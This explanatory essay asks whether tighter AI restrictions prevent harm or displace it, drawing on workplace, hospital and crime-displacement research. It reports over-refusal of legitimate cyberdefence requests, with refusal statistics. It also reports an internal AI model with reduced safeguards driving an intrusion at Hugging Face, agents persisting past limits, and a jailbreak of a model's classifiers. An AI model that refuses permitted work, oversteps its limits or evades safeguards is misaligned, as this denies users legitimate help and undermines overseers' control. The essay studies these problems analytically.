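# Do tighter restrictions on capable, helpful AI reduce risk or move it elsewhere?

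## Restrictions, workarounds and displacement

AI developers, employers and governments restrict what AI models may do and who may use them, to prevent harm. A restriction here means any rule or mechanism meant to stop a use or an action, such as a trained refusal, a filter, an access rule, a sealed test environment or a law. People and some AI systems sometimes look for a workaround, a way to reach the same goal while avoiding the restriction. The harm that a stricter rule was meant to prevent may then occur elsewhere. Criminologists have studied the same problem for decades and call it displacement, and some of the vocabulary used here comes from them.

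In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. To reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, its security analysts first sent the material to leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The analysts then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own machines and finished the job in hours, when it usually takes days.

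This was a case of over-refusal, which means declining a harmless or legitimate request. It is a single case, and Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Hugging Face did not name the providers and that nobody ran a matched comparison of the models. The incident therefore cannot show how often such refusals occur. Hugging Face said it did not regard the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI soon admitted Hugging Face to its programme of wider access for trusted users, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails* (2026) reported.

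### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions on AI differ in who enforces them and whom they bind.

| Restriction | How it works | Who enforces it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model itself declines a request | The developer, through training | Anyone using an unaltered copy of the model |
| Input and output filters | Separate software screens requests and answers | The company hosting the model | Everyone who reaches the model through that host |
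| Identity checks | The provider opens a model or function only to approved users | The provider, sometimes together with a government | People who cannot or will not qualify |
| Sealed environment ("sandbox") | Barriers cut the model off from networks, files or accounts | The organisation running the model | The model, and its user only indirectly |
| Law | A state forbids a use or release, or requires a licence for it | Regulators and courts | Companies and people within the state's reach |

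Developers use trained refusals and filters to carry out their refusal policies, the rules on which requests a model declines and how. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Trained refusals have a longer record of failure. Developers train models to withstand known attacks, but attackers keep finding new ones, and one crowd-sourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Bengio and colleagues also note that isolating a model limits both the damage it can do and the tasks it can finish.

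How well a restriction works depends largely on where the model runs. Filters and identity checks run on the provider's servers, so they have no effect on a copy that someone has downloaded. Trained refusals remain in a downloaded copy, but anyone who has the weights can alter the model.

Providers often combine several kinds of restriction. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse. Requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, if the classifiers flagged them as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying Fable 5's abilities into a rival. Selected cyberdefenders received the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters.

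Three days later the US Commerce Department added a legal restriction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Nobody could verify nationality on every request, so both models became unavailable worldwide, as SANS, a security training organisation, observed. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans, including defenders. The government lifted it about three weeks later, DW reported.

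A restriction is enforceable if it still holds when the person or system it binds has a reason to get around it. A filter may stop nearly every casual request and still not meet this standard.

### Capability, helpfulness and controllability

A model's capability, helpfulness and controllability are easy to confuse. Capability is what the model can do at its best. Helpfulness is how readily and persistently it works towards what its user asked for. Controllability is how reliably its developer or operator can keep the model and its users within set limits.

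Helpfulness can rise without any rise in capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 gives more help to a defender dealing with a live exploit. Capability can also rise while controllability stays about the same. Anthropic found Mythos 5 more capable than Opus 4.8, yet an automated assessment found a similar, low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, in both. An unchanged rate of misbehaviour is less reassuring in a stronger model, which can do more damage each time it misbehaves.

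Controlling what users do with a model is separate from controlling how the model itself behaves. With its classifiers switched on, Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, but the tests did not include attempts to evade these safeguards. The government soon received reports of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and then issued its export order, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026).

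### Two routes of failure

A restriction can fail through the user or through the model. When it fails through the user, the model does what someone asks, and that person has either got past the restriction or gone to another tool. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats misuse in this way: the user supplies the harmful objective, and the system need not depart from the user's intention at all. The paper expresses what an assisted person can do as a function of three quantities:

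effective capability = f(the user's own capability, the AI's capability, outside access)

The function has no measured values, and it does not assume that AI assistance always helps. It mainly serves as a reminder that any claim about added danger needs a baseline. For a restriction, the relevant baseline is the tool a blocked person turns to instead. If that substitute is nearly as capable for the task, blocking the original tool changes little.

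People with harmless aims take this route too. Employees who find an approved tool too limited may turn to shadow use, which means using tools or practices that their employer has not approved and usually cannot see. Field studies of office staff have documented it in detail.

A restriction can fail through the model without anyone intending harm. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools and computers, may meet a limit and look for a way past it in order to finish. Overpersistence means continuing past a limit where the agent should have stopped or asked. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation identified one of the company's internal research models, running in a hacking evaluation with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the intrusion at Hugging Face. The incident involved both kinds of failure, because a model went beyond its limits and the people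 investigating the damage then had to go around the safeguards on other models.

Both routes may widen as models improve. People will put more effort into reaching a more useful tool. In Commey's simple mathematical model, actors choose how much effort to put into finding a substitute, and their best choice rises with the value of access. Anthropic expected determined attempts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards for the same reason. Models are also taking on longer tasks, which give them more occasions to run into a limit. Researchers track this growth with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A more persistent agent also tries more ways around a limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they hit such limits, while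 a newer long-running one often kept trying. The widening is not inevitable, because developers can use better models to build better filters and monitors.

### The displacement argument

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to the Hugging Face incident by arguing that American companies had no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty, Forlini reported. That is a large conclusion to draw from a few refused requests. As a general argument against tighter restrictions, it needs four premises:

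1. Restrictions burden legitimate users.
2. Blocked people look for substitutes.
3. The substitutes are good enough.
4. Harm through the substitutes is no smaller.

If all four hold, a stricter rule burdens legitimate users without preventing any harm. The rule could still be worth that burden if many would-be misusers give up, find only poor substitutes, or do less harm with the substitutes they find.

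The burden on legitimate users is the easiest part to document. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about hardening a system. They refused more often when the user claimed to have authorisation (21.8%, against 11.6% otherwise). All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, and they count vague answers as refusals. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, link the problem to policies that ban broad topics, and propose weighing each request's offensive risk against its defensive benefit. Anthropic's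 newer filters sent requests to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but that is an average across all users, and the rate among security analysts may be much higher.

Whether people look for substitutes when they are blocked depends on who they are. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the example of a casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. Career criminals are more likely to persist. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) applies similar reasoning to sexual deepfakes made without consent. Many of the perpetrators are minors with little technical skill, and extra barriers may deter them even though less restricted video models are already in circulation. The paper supports this by analogy with online piracy, where determined users still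 find copies and casual users move towards legal services. The analogy is plausible but does not show how many people give up.

Commey cites hacking evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence of how good the substitutes are. In July 2026 the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months the previous year. A short gap supports the displacement argument, but an adequate substitute for one task may be inadequate for another. For example, a model that finds software flaws cannot necessarily carry out a whole intrusion. The user also needs the means to run the model. Anyone may download Kimi K3, a large Chinese model whose weights came out in July 2026, but its developer recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips. Many organisations lack the staff and machines that allowed Hugging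 Face to run its own model during an emergency.

Comparing harms is harder because switching tools changes more than the answers a person receives. An attacker who switches to a self-run model is no longer monitored by the provider, so the same misuse may become harder to detect. The same switch can help a defender, as when Hugging Face kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside its own systems. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told AsiaOne that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. If he is right, a restriction could even raise total harm. In the same AsiaOne report, however, the financial analyst Shrenik Kothari favoured giving different users different levels of access over removing the safeguards.

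Office security rules, crime prevention, bans on AI tools, chatbot refusals, open-weight models, limited releases and autonomous agents each test one or more of these premises. The premises need some adjustment for agents, because the model itself faces the restriction and its "substitute" is another route to the same result.

### Prevention, delay, displacement and diffusion

A tighter restriction can affect harm in four ways, and several may occur together. It can prevent harm if the blocked person gives up, or delay it. It can displace harm to another place, tool, time or method. It can also reduce harm where the restriction does not apply, which is called diffusion of benefits and is the opposite of displacement.

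A restriction can reduce harm even if it displaces some of it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* gives the example of a measure that cuts crime by 100 offences in one area while 50 more occur in a comparison area, a net reduction of 50. The guide calls displacement "benign" when the displaced crime does less harm than before, and "malign" when it does more, for instance by shifting crime onto more vulnerable victims. The same distinction applies to AI restrictions. Ten fraudsters who switch to a weaker model may do less damage than before, while one who switches to a better tool may do more.

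A restriction that only delays attackers can still give defenders time to repair a weakness, provided that it delays attackers longer than defenders. Commey models this by assuming that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). With illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years, so the restriction delays defenders longer. The result reverses if attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5. Releasing the model would then add about 3.7 times as much expected capability to attackers as to defenders at the one-year mark, assuming that it is equally useful to both.

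Casual misusers have few substitutes and gain almost the full benefit of a release, which complicates the calculation. Commey ran a fuller version of the model over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each of four policies, ranging from controlled access to releasing weights with minimal restrictions, came out best in some of them. No one has measured the real rates at which attackers and defenders find substitutes, so we can use the model to identify which facts matter, but not yet to determine which policy is right.

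According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, diffusion occurs in crime prevention because offenders who hear of a new measure are unsure how far it extends, and some hold back in places it does not cover. *Video Deepfake Abuse* suggests a similar effect in AI, where safeguards at the major developers keep harmful uses from becoming normal and give others an incentive to adopt compatible safeguards. The paper does not quantify the harm avoided this way.

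Displaced harm is also difficult to count. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that offenders may move to jurisdictions without available data, or to offences that victims seldom report, which would lead studies to understate displacement. Similarly, an AI provider can count the requests its filters stopped, but it cannot see what the same people did next on a model they had downloaded.

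## Workplace security rules and the staff who work around them

Employers restricted what people could do with computers long before anyone restricted AI models, and researchers have studied how staff react since at least the 1990s. An employer is well placed to enforce its rules because it owns the equipment, knows each user by name, and can discipline or dismiss people who disobey. Most staff also share its interest in keeping attackers out. A company that hosts an AI model has much less control over its customers, some of whom want to do harm. The office is therefore a favourable setting for restrictions, and malice probably doesn't explain most of the workarounds researchers find there.

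### Shadow security

*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. The employees worked in the US or the UK, in departments ranging from customer service to finance, and had volunteered through an invitation in the company newsletter. In interviews of about 50 minutes, they were asked what they knew about the company's security policies and how they had experienced them, but were not pressed to admit breaking rules.

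All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described active steps they took to protect it. But 53 said a security mechanism had blocked their main task, and 43 said they had worked outside the rules when this happened. Security procedures slowed down the work of 47 participants, and 37 wrote down passwords for systems they seldom used. Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for what staff do when they cannot follow the official rule, or think they cannot, but still try to protect their employer's information in their own way. The term covers someone who writes down a password and hides the paper, but not someone who does not care who sees it.

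The interviews and several related studies suggest that hidden workarounds usually start with the effort a rule demands. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that the decision to comply depends largely on the burdens and benefits for the individual. The "budget" is the limited effort a person will put into security, and they found that compliance declines once that limit is reached. A new login step may look trivial to the team that introduces it, but it uses up effort that staff might otherwise have put into a more important precaution.

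The budget is a helpful metaphor rather than a measured quantity. *Unpacking security policy compliance* (Blythe, Coventry and Little, 2015) notes that some surveys found people comply less when a precaution is more burdensome, while another found no relationship. Blythe and colleagues also interviewed 20 employees of two organisations and concluded that people's motives differ from one precaution to another. A survey that treats compliance as a single behaviour may miss an effect that is strong for passwords and weak for software updates.

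Rules that add effort irritate people, but a rule that stops their work forces them to choose between following it and doing their job, and employers ultimately judge most staff on how well they do their job. One participant in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues described a new team member who waited about four months for official access to the company's systems and used other people's accounts in the meantime. By the time he received access, he was about to leave. Thirteen participants mentioned borrowed accounts, and 38 said slow IT support had at times forced them to find their own solutions.

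The employee then finds a private substitute, which today may be an unapproved AI tool but in 2014 was more often an ordinary memory stick. One participant, who did not have the encrypted stick that the policy required, moved files on an unencrypted one and deleted them afterwards, which "isn't perfect but it's quicker". Deleting the files made this feel safe, although someone who finds a lost stick can often recover them. Substitutes also spread within teams. Fifty-seven participants said they worked out what security messages meant by talking to their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. One participant described the result as "not policy, my own best practice".

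The security team usually cannot see the workaround. If two people share an account, the log records everything they both do under one person's name. Widespread rule-breaking also makes a real attack harder to notice. Staff may stop reporting problems as well, and the security team may then take the lack of complaints as evidence that a rule is working. Eight participants said the company appeared to ignore their concerns.

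Outside researchers have trouble seeing workarounds too. In the hospital study *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021), researchers never saw staff share login details, and most interviewees denied doing it. But five members of the hospital's support team acknowledged that it happened.

Interviews are good evidence that workarounds exist and that conscientious people resort to them, but much weaker evidence of how common workarounds are. The participants in the 2014 study were volunteers from a single company, and the figure of 43 is the number who described a practice, not an estimate for the whole workforce. Kirlappos (2016) broadened the evidence in a doctoral thesis with 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large organisations. In *Beyond the Office Walls*, Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024) found shadow security among 20 remote workers,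 but warn that people who describe their own behaviour may leave out what reflects badly on them. Interviews also do not compare the number of security breaches with and without a rule, so they cannot show whether the rule raised or lowered total harm.

### Forced password changes

Password rules allow a more exact test, because researchers can compare what a rule was meant to achieve with the passwords people chose. For decades, many employers made staff change their passwords every few months so that a thief who had obtained an old password would lose access to the account.

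Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, used the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina to measure how often an attacker who knew one password could work out a later one. An attacker who could test many guesses on their own computer could find the new password from the old one in 41% of accounts, with an expected effort of less than three seconds each. Against a live login page, which permits only a few attempts, the figure was 17%. The account holders had all obeyed the rule to change their passwords, but many had made changes so small that an attacker could guess the new password from the old one.

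The rule still gave some protection. The new password withstood this method in 59% of accounts in the first test and 83% in the second, although a better method might have guessed more of them. Earlier researchers had reported that frequent changes also lead people to choose simpler passwords. Zhang and colleagues could not check this claim because they had no comparable set of passwords from a system without forced changes.

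Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2018), in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, surveyed US workers to see whether forced password changes backfire. In 356 usable responses, they found no sign that people who had to change their passwords chose simpler ones or reused passwords from other accounts more often. The new passwords did not seem any stronger than the old ones either. These are self-reports from an online panel, and people may misjudge the strength of their own passwords, but the results weaken the claim that forced changes made security worse.

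The clearest drawback of forced password changes was the time they took. Habib and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 4,573 employees of the US Department of Commerce, who had nine work passwords on average. By the survey's estimate, employees spent 12.4 hours a year changing passwords if they had to do so every 90 days, and 18.6 hours if every 60 days. A rule that takes this much time for a modest benefit is a poor one, even if it does not increase harm.

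The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards for federal agencies, eventually reversed the official advice, and its 2017 guidelines recommended against routine password changes. When Habib and colleagues did their survey, the payment card industry's standard and a widely used international standard still recommended them. NIST's current edition, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues' *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), goes further. Its part on passwords, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, prohibits organisations from requiring periodic changes, though they must force a change when there is evidence that someone else has obtained the password. It also prohibits rules that demand a mixture of letters, numbers and symbols.

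NIST relaxed some requirements but tightened others. A password that serves as the only proof of identity must now have at least 15 characters. Organisations must also reject commonly used or compromised passwords, limit failed login attempts, and let people use password managers, which remember passwords for them. Much of the burden has therefore moved from the employee's memory to the system. For accounts that need stronger protection, Temoshok and colleagues require organisations to offer a login method that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into revealing their credentials. At the highest of the three security levels, this method is compulsory.

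The guidelines also acknowledge that very few technical controls can detect or stop people willingly sharing their credentials. A login system may keep out strangers but fail to stop an employee from lending an account to a colleague.

### Hospital computers

Hospital staff often have urgent reasons to lend an account or leave a computer unlocked. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. They concluded that workarounds were the norm, rarely led to punishment, and were often taught by staff to one another as correct practice. Staff shared passwords and posted them in plain view, and at one hospital they defeated the sensors that should have locked unattended computers. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* (2025) describes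 similar habits at two small Swedish hospitals, where staff left a patient registration system logged in for everyone to use.

The effort the rules demanded helps explain this. One doctor complained to Koppel and colleagues about a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes and took a minute to log back in to. The doctor estimated that logging in took up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. Another said that people who visited a hospital only once a month could spend as long getting an expired password reset as treating patients.

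Some workarounds had serious consequences. A hospital technician used a doctor's code to create false patient reports. Doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient because someone had left a computer open at another patient's record. A doctor who could not find a drug in the hospital's electronic list typed the order into a text box instead. Nobody saw the order, and the patient lost half his stomach.

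Following the software's requirements could also be dangerous. One hospital's system would not let clinicians end a session until they had ordered a blood thinner for certain patients, even those already taking one. For those patients, clinicians had to order a second dose, which could have been lethal, and then log in again to cancel it. Koppel and colleagues did not count such incidents or compare them with the intrusions that the login rules prevented, so we don't know whether the rules or the workarounds hurt patients more often.

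### A model of circumvention

Dey, Ghoshal and Lahiri (2018), in *Security Circumvention*, modelled this trade-off mathematically. An organisation decides whether to introduce a stricter control and how much training and enforcement, including monitoring and penalties, to combine with it. Each user then compares the benefit of circumventing the control, w, with the expected cost, p, which includes the risk of punishment, the trouble of finding a way around the control, and any guilt about harming the employer. A user circumvents the control if the net benefit, v = w − p, is positive.

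Users differ, and the model spreads their net benefits evenly over a range. With no training or enforcement, the middle of the range is c, the average net benefit, and the range extends a distance α on either side. Enforcement at level y lowers everyone's net benefit by y. Training at level x narrows the range, so that it extends only α/(1 + x) on either side. Dey and colleagues assume this because people with better information should have more similar views of the costs and benefits. The share of users who circumvent the control, s, is the part of the range that lies above zero:

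s = 1/2 + (1 + x)(c − y)/(2α)

The formula holds as long as the result is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a control would save the organisation one unit of loss if everyone obeyed it. If a share s of staff circumvent it, its actual value is 1 − µs, before the costs of training and enforcement. Here µ is the damage that would result if everyone circumvented the control, relative to the loss it was supposed to prevent. If µ is 1, people who circumvent the control only cancel their own share of its protection. If µ is greater than 1, circumvention adds a new danger. For example, an employee who uses an outside service to reach a blocked website faces the original risk from the website and a further risk from the service.

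The control does net harm when µs exceeds 1. Because s cannot exceed 1, this can happen only if µ is greater than 1, meaning the workaround is more dangerous than the behaviour the rule forbids. The same condition applies to the argument that restrictions merely displace harm. If the substitute is no worse than the original, a rule that most people evade is weak but still does some good, apart from what it costs to run. Showing that a rule backfires requires knowing both how many people evade it and how much worse their substitute is.

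In a simple example, α = 2 and c = −1, with no training or enforcement. The average user is better off obeying, but the net benefit of circumvention ranges from −3 to 1, so a quarter of users still gain from it. If µ = 3, the control keeps a quarter of its value. If µ = 5, the organisation would be better off without it. Raising enforcement to 0.5 halves the share of users who circumvent the control, and its value is then positive in both cases. The table also shows what happens if circumvention becomes more attractive and c rises to −0.5.

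| Average net benefit, c | Enforcement, y | Share who circumvent, s | Value if µ = 3 | Value if µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.875 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

These values leave out the cost of enforcement. In the model, training costs βx²/2 and enforcement costs γy²/2, so doubling either one quadruples its cost. Dey and colleagues find that an organisation that adopts the control should always use some of both. For example, when c = −1, µ = 3 and β = γ = 3, an organisation that relies on enforcement alone does best at y = 0.25, where the control is worth about 0.34 after costs. The best combination, x = y = 1/3, raises that value to 0.5 and reduces the share who circumvent the control to about 6%. The two measures strengthen each other because training draws people closer to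 the average, and enforcement makes the average less favourable to circumvention.

The organisation in this example could stop the remaining 6%, but doing so would cost more than it saved. Dey and colleagues show that this is the usual outcome when training and enforcement are moderately expensive. If they are cheap enough, the organisation should eliminate circumvention. If both are very expensive, it should not introduce the control. In the middle range, if either becomes more expensive, the organisation should cut back on both.

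Dey, Ghoshal and Lahiri published a later version of the analysis, *Circumventing Circumvention*, in *Management Science* in 2022. They again found that education and enforcement often work better together, but added the condition "unless circumvention is rampant". They also found that an organisation can have reasons to tolerate some circumvention even when both measures are cheap.

The 2018 formula suggests one possible reason for the condition. If c − y is positive, more than half of users gain from circumvention, and additional training increases s because people who wrongly thought circumvention was not worth the trouble learn that it is. The 2018 model largely excludes this case by assuming that c is negative, on the grounds that a control most people want to evade is probably not worth having.

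The model also suggests that more staff will circumvent a control when the tool it blocks is more useful, although this is an inference and not a result that Dey and colleagues report. Staff gain more from reaching a better tool, so c should rise as a blocked tool improves. In the example, if c rises from −1 to −0.5, the share who circumvent the control rises from 25% to 37.5%. With µ = 3, a control that had kept a quarter of its value now does net harm. An equal rise in enforcement would bring the share back to 25%, but each further improvement in the tool would cost more to offset. Even if the organisation again chose the best mix of training and enforcement, at the same costs as before, the control's value after costs would fall from 0.5 to 0.025.

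This calculation changes only c. A better tool might also be safer, which would lower µ, or more dangerous to leave unrestricted, which would make the control more valuable. An employer can also lower c by making it easier to comply. Dey and colleagues give the example of single sign-on, which lets staff log in once instead of remembering a password for every system. An approved tool that is nearly as good as the blocked one should have a similar effect.

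All the numbers above are illustrative, and Dey and colleagues did not estimate µ or c from real organisations. They acknowledge that training may change the average as well as the spread, and that real organisations have limited budgets. The model also leaves out the value of work that staff complete through a workaround and the time lost by people who follow the rules. Both omissions matter in a hospital, where a borrowed login may let a nurse treat a patient sooner.

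### Strict controls that reduced harm

Researchers have measured the overall effect of one strict hospital control, the barcode check on medicines. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's label. The system warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time does not match the order.

Nurses also work around barcode systems for administering medication. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, observed nurses, interviewed staff and examined computer logs across five hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, including torn labels, missing wristbands, faulty scanners, failing batteries and emergencies. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications in one month of records from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

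That percentage does not measure dangerous behaviour. A nurse who cannot scan a torn label may have good reason to override the system, and has to record the reason. Some riskier workarounds did not count as overrides, because the log showed a normal scan even though the nurse had not scanned the wristband on the patient. Koppel and colleagues listed the errors each workaround could cause, such as giving a drug to the wrong patient, but did not measure how often those errors happened.

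*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010) compared error rates on units of a large teaching hospital before and after it introduced barcode checks together with electronic medication records. Observers watched more than 14,000 doses, according to the health technology news site Digital Health. They recorded non-timing errors in 11.5% of doses on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it, a relative reduction of 41.4%. Errors in copying out doctors' orders disappeared.

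The observers counted errors whether or not the nurse had followed the procedure. If nurses on these units used workarounds, the 6.8% already includes the resulting mistakes. In the model by Dey and colleagues, µs was less than 1, counting only medication errors. A control can therefore be worth having even if staff sometimes evade it, and a long list of workarounds does not show that it has failed.

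The study covered only one hospital, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Robert Chang, who reviewed it for *The Hospitalist*, a magazine for hospital doctors, noted that it counted potential rather than actual harm to patients, and that it compared units that adopted the system early with those that adopted it late. The hospital already used electronic ordering and barcodes in its pharmacy, so the results may not apply to hospitals that did not.

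*Bar code technology and medication administration error* (Young, Slebodnik and Sands, 2010) reviewed the research available at the time and found that barcodes did not unequivocally reduce errors, but did reveal errors that standard safety methods had missed. A hospital that detects more of its errors may appear to be making more of them, which makes some comparisons misleading. Poon and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using observers on units with and without barcodes.

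How well a control fits the work may explain part of the variation. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of interview and observation studies, concludes that barcode systems improve accuracy and consistency, but poor fit with clinical work and frequent interruptions can easily undermine these benefits. Many of the causes that Koppel and colleagues recorded in 2008 were practical faults of this kind. A hospital can fix scanners and replace damaged wristbands without relaxing the rule.

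There are similar examples in offices, although the evidence is weaker. In the multinational company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, 19 participants said they behaved securely because a precaution took little effort or was part of another routine. One worked near a new wing where nobody would have a fixed desk. Staff there would have to put their papers away every evening because they would not know where they would sit the next day, so they would follow the company's clear-desk rule without extra monitoring.

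Kirlappos and colleagues accept that technical controls staff cannot avoid may prevent shadow security, but they expect such controls to cause resentment and make staff less willing to cooperate with the security team. This concern is reasonable, though the interviews do not show how much security an employer loses as a result. An employer might accept a good deal of resentment for a control that reliably prevents a very dangerous action.

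Total harm is much harder to measure in an office than on a hospital ward. An observer on the ward can see whether the patient receives the right drug, with or without a workaround. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020) used disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals, so that the results did not depend on what nurses were willing to admit. But if an employee copies a file to a private device and the file leaks, the employer may never find out, or may find out months later and be unable to trace the cause. Criminologists face a similar difficulty, but they have been able to count offences in the places where crime was likely to move.

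## Crime prevention, where displacement has been measured

Police record offences by place and date, so criminologists can check whether crime that disappears from one street reappears on the next. They have done this for decades, partly because critics of locks, cameras and patrols have argued that offenders just move elsewhere. Their research is the strongest evidence against assuming that a restriction only displaces harm, although the averages obscure variation in the results.

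### How often crime moves

*Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This approach uses measures such as stronger locks, cameras and street closures to make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding where it would happen. Many evaluations covered several areas or types of crime, so the review contains 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

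These figures show how often each effect appeared but not how large it was, so a few extra burglaries count the same as all the crime moving to the next estate. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime displaced to other places with the crime prevented. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

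The overall figures of 26% and 27% are close, but the results also vary by type of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down 572 of the observations by what offenders might have changed.

| What might change | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
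| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for changes of place, which make up almost half the observations. Displacement was more common for every other type of change, though there were few observations for method and time. Someone who switches from one AI model to another has changed method, and criminologists have much less evidence about changes of method than about changes of place.

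### Focused policing

Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, reviewed 44 studies of policing concentrated on small areas, such as extra patrols and crackdowns. Displacement to nearby areas was hardly rare: 39% of the studies reported it, while 43% reported diffusion. For 16 studies, Bowers and colleagues could also calculate the size of the effects, using an odds ratio:

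odds ratio = (target before × control after) / (target after × control before)

Each term is a number of crimes, and the control is a comparable area without the extra policing. A ratio above 1 means crime fell in the target area relative to the control. For the area around the target, the ratio calculated the same way is above 1 if benefits spread and below 1 if crime moved there.

Some studies allowed several calculations, for instance for different crimes, so Bowers and colleagues averaged the most favourable and least favourable results separately. The most favourable results gave ratios of 1.39 in the target areas and 1.14 in the surrounding areas. The least favourable gave 1.15 and 1.04, though the 1.04 is so close to 1 that it could be due to chance. Even in the least favourable results, crime in the surrounding areas did not rise on average. The five randomised experiments, which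 give the most reliable evidence, had average ratios of 1.34 and 1.15.

Arrests might explain some of the diffusion, since a burglar in custody cannot break into houses anywhere. Bowers and colleagues could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely to be the main explanation because locks and street closures produce a similar pattern without relying on arrests.

Later reviews mostly agree. *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of crime prevention in particular places and concluded that these measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. The reviews overlap, so their findings are not independent. One of the largest, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), covers 65 studies of policing in "hot spots", the small places where crime is concentrated. It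 found diffusion more likely than displacement overall, with several exceptions. For example, foot patrols in Philadelphia reduced violent street crime by 23% but displaced some of it nearby, though less than they prevented.

The most important exception comes from Bogotá. For *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, improved municipal services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to neighbouring ones. Total crime did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and the results rule out a reduction of more than 2% from the two measures together. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggested that crimes with a lasting motive, such as theft for money, may move more readily than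 crimes of passion.

The Bogotá experiment was randomised and far larger than most, so it deserves more weight than a simple count of studies would give it. It also tested the policy at a scale closer to that of governments and large AI companies. However, it covered only one city and does not disprove the other findings.

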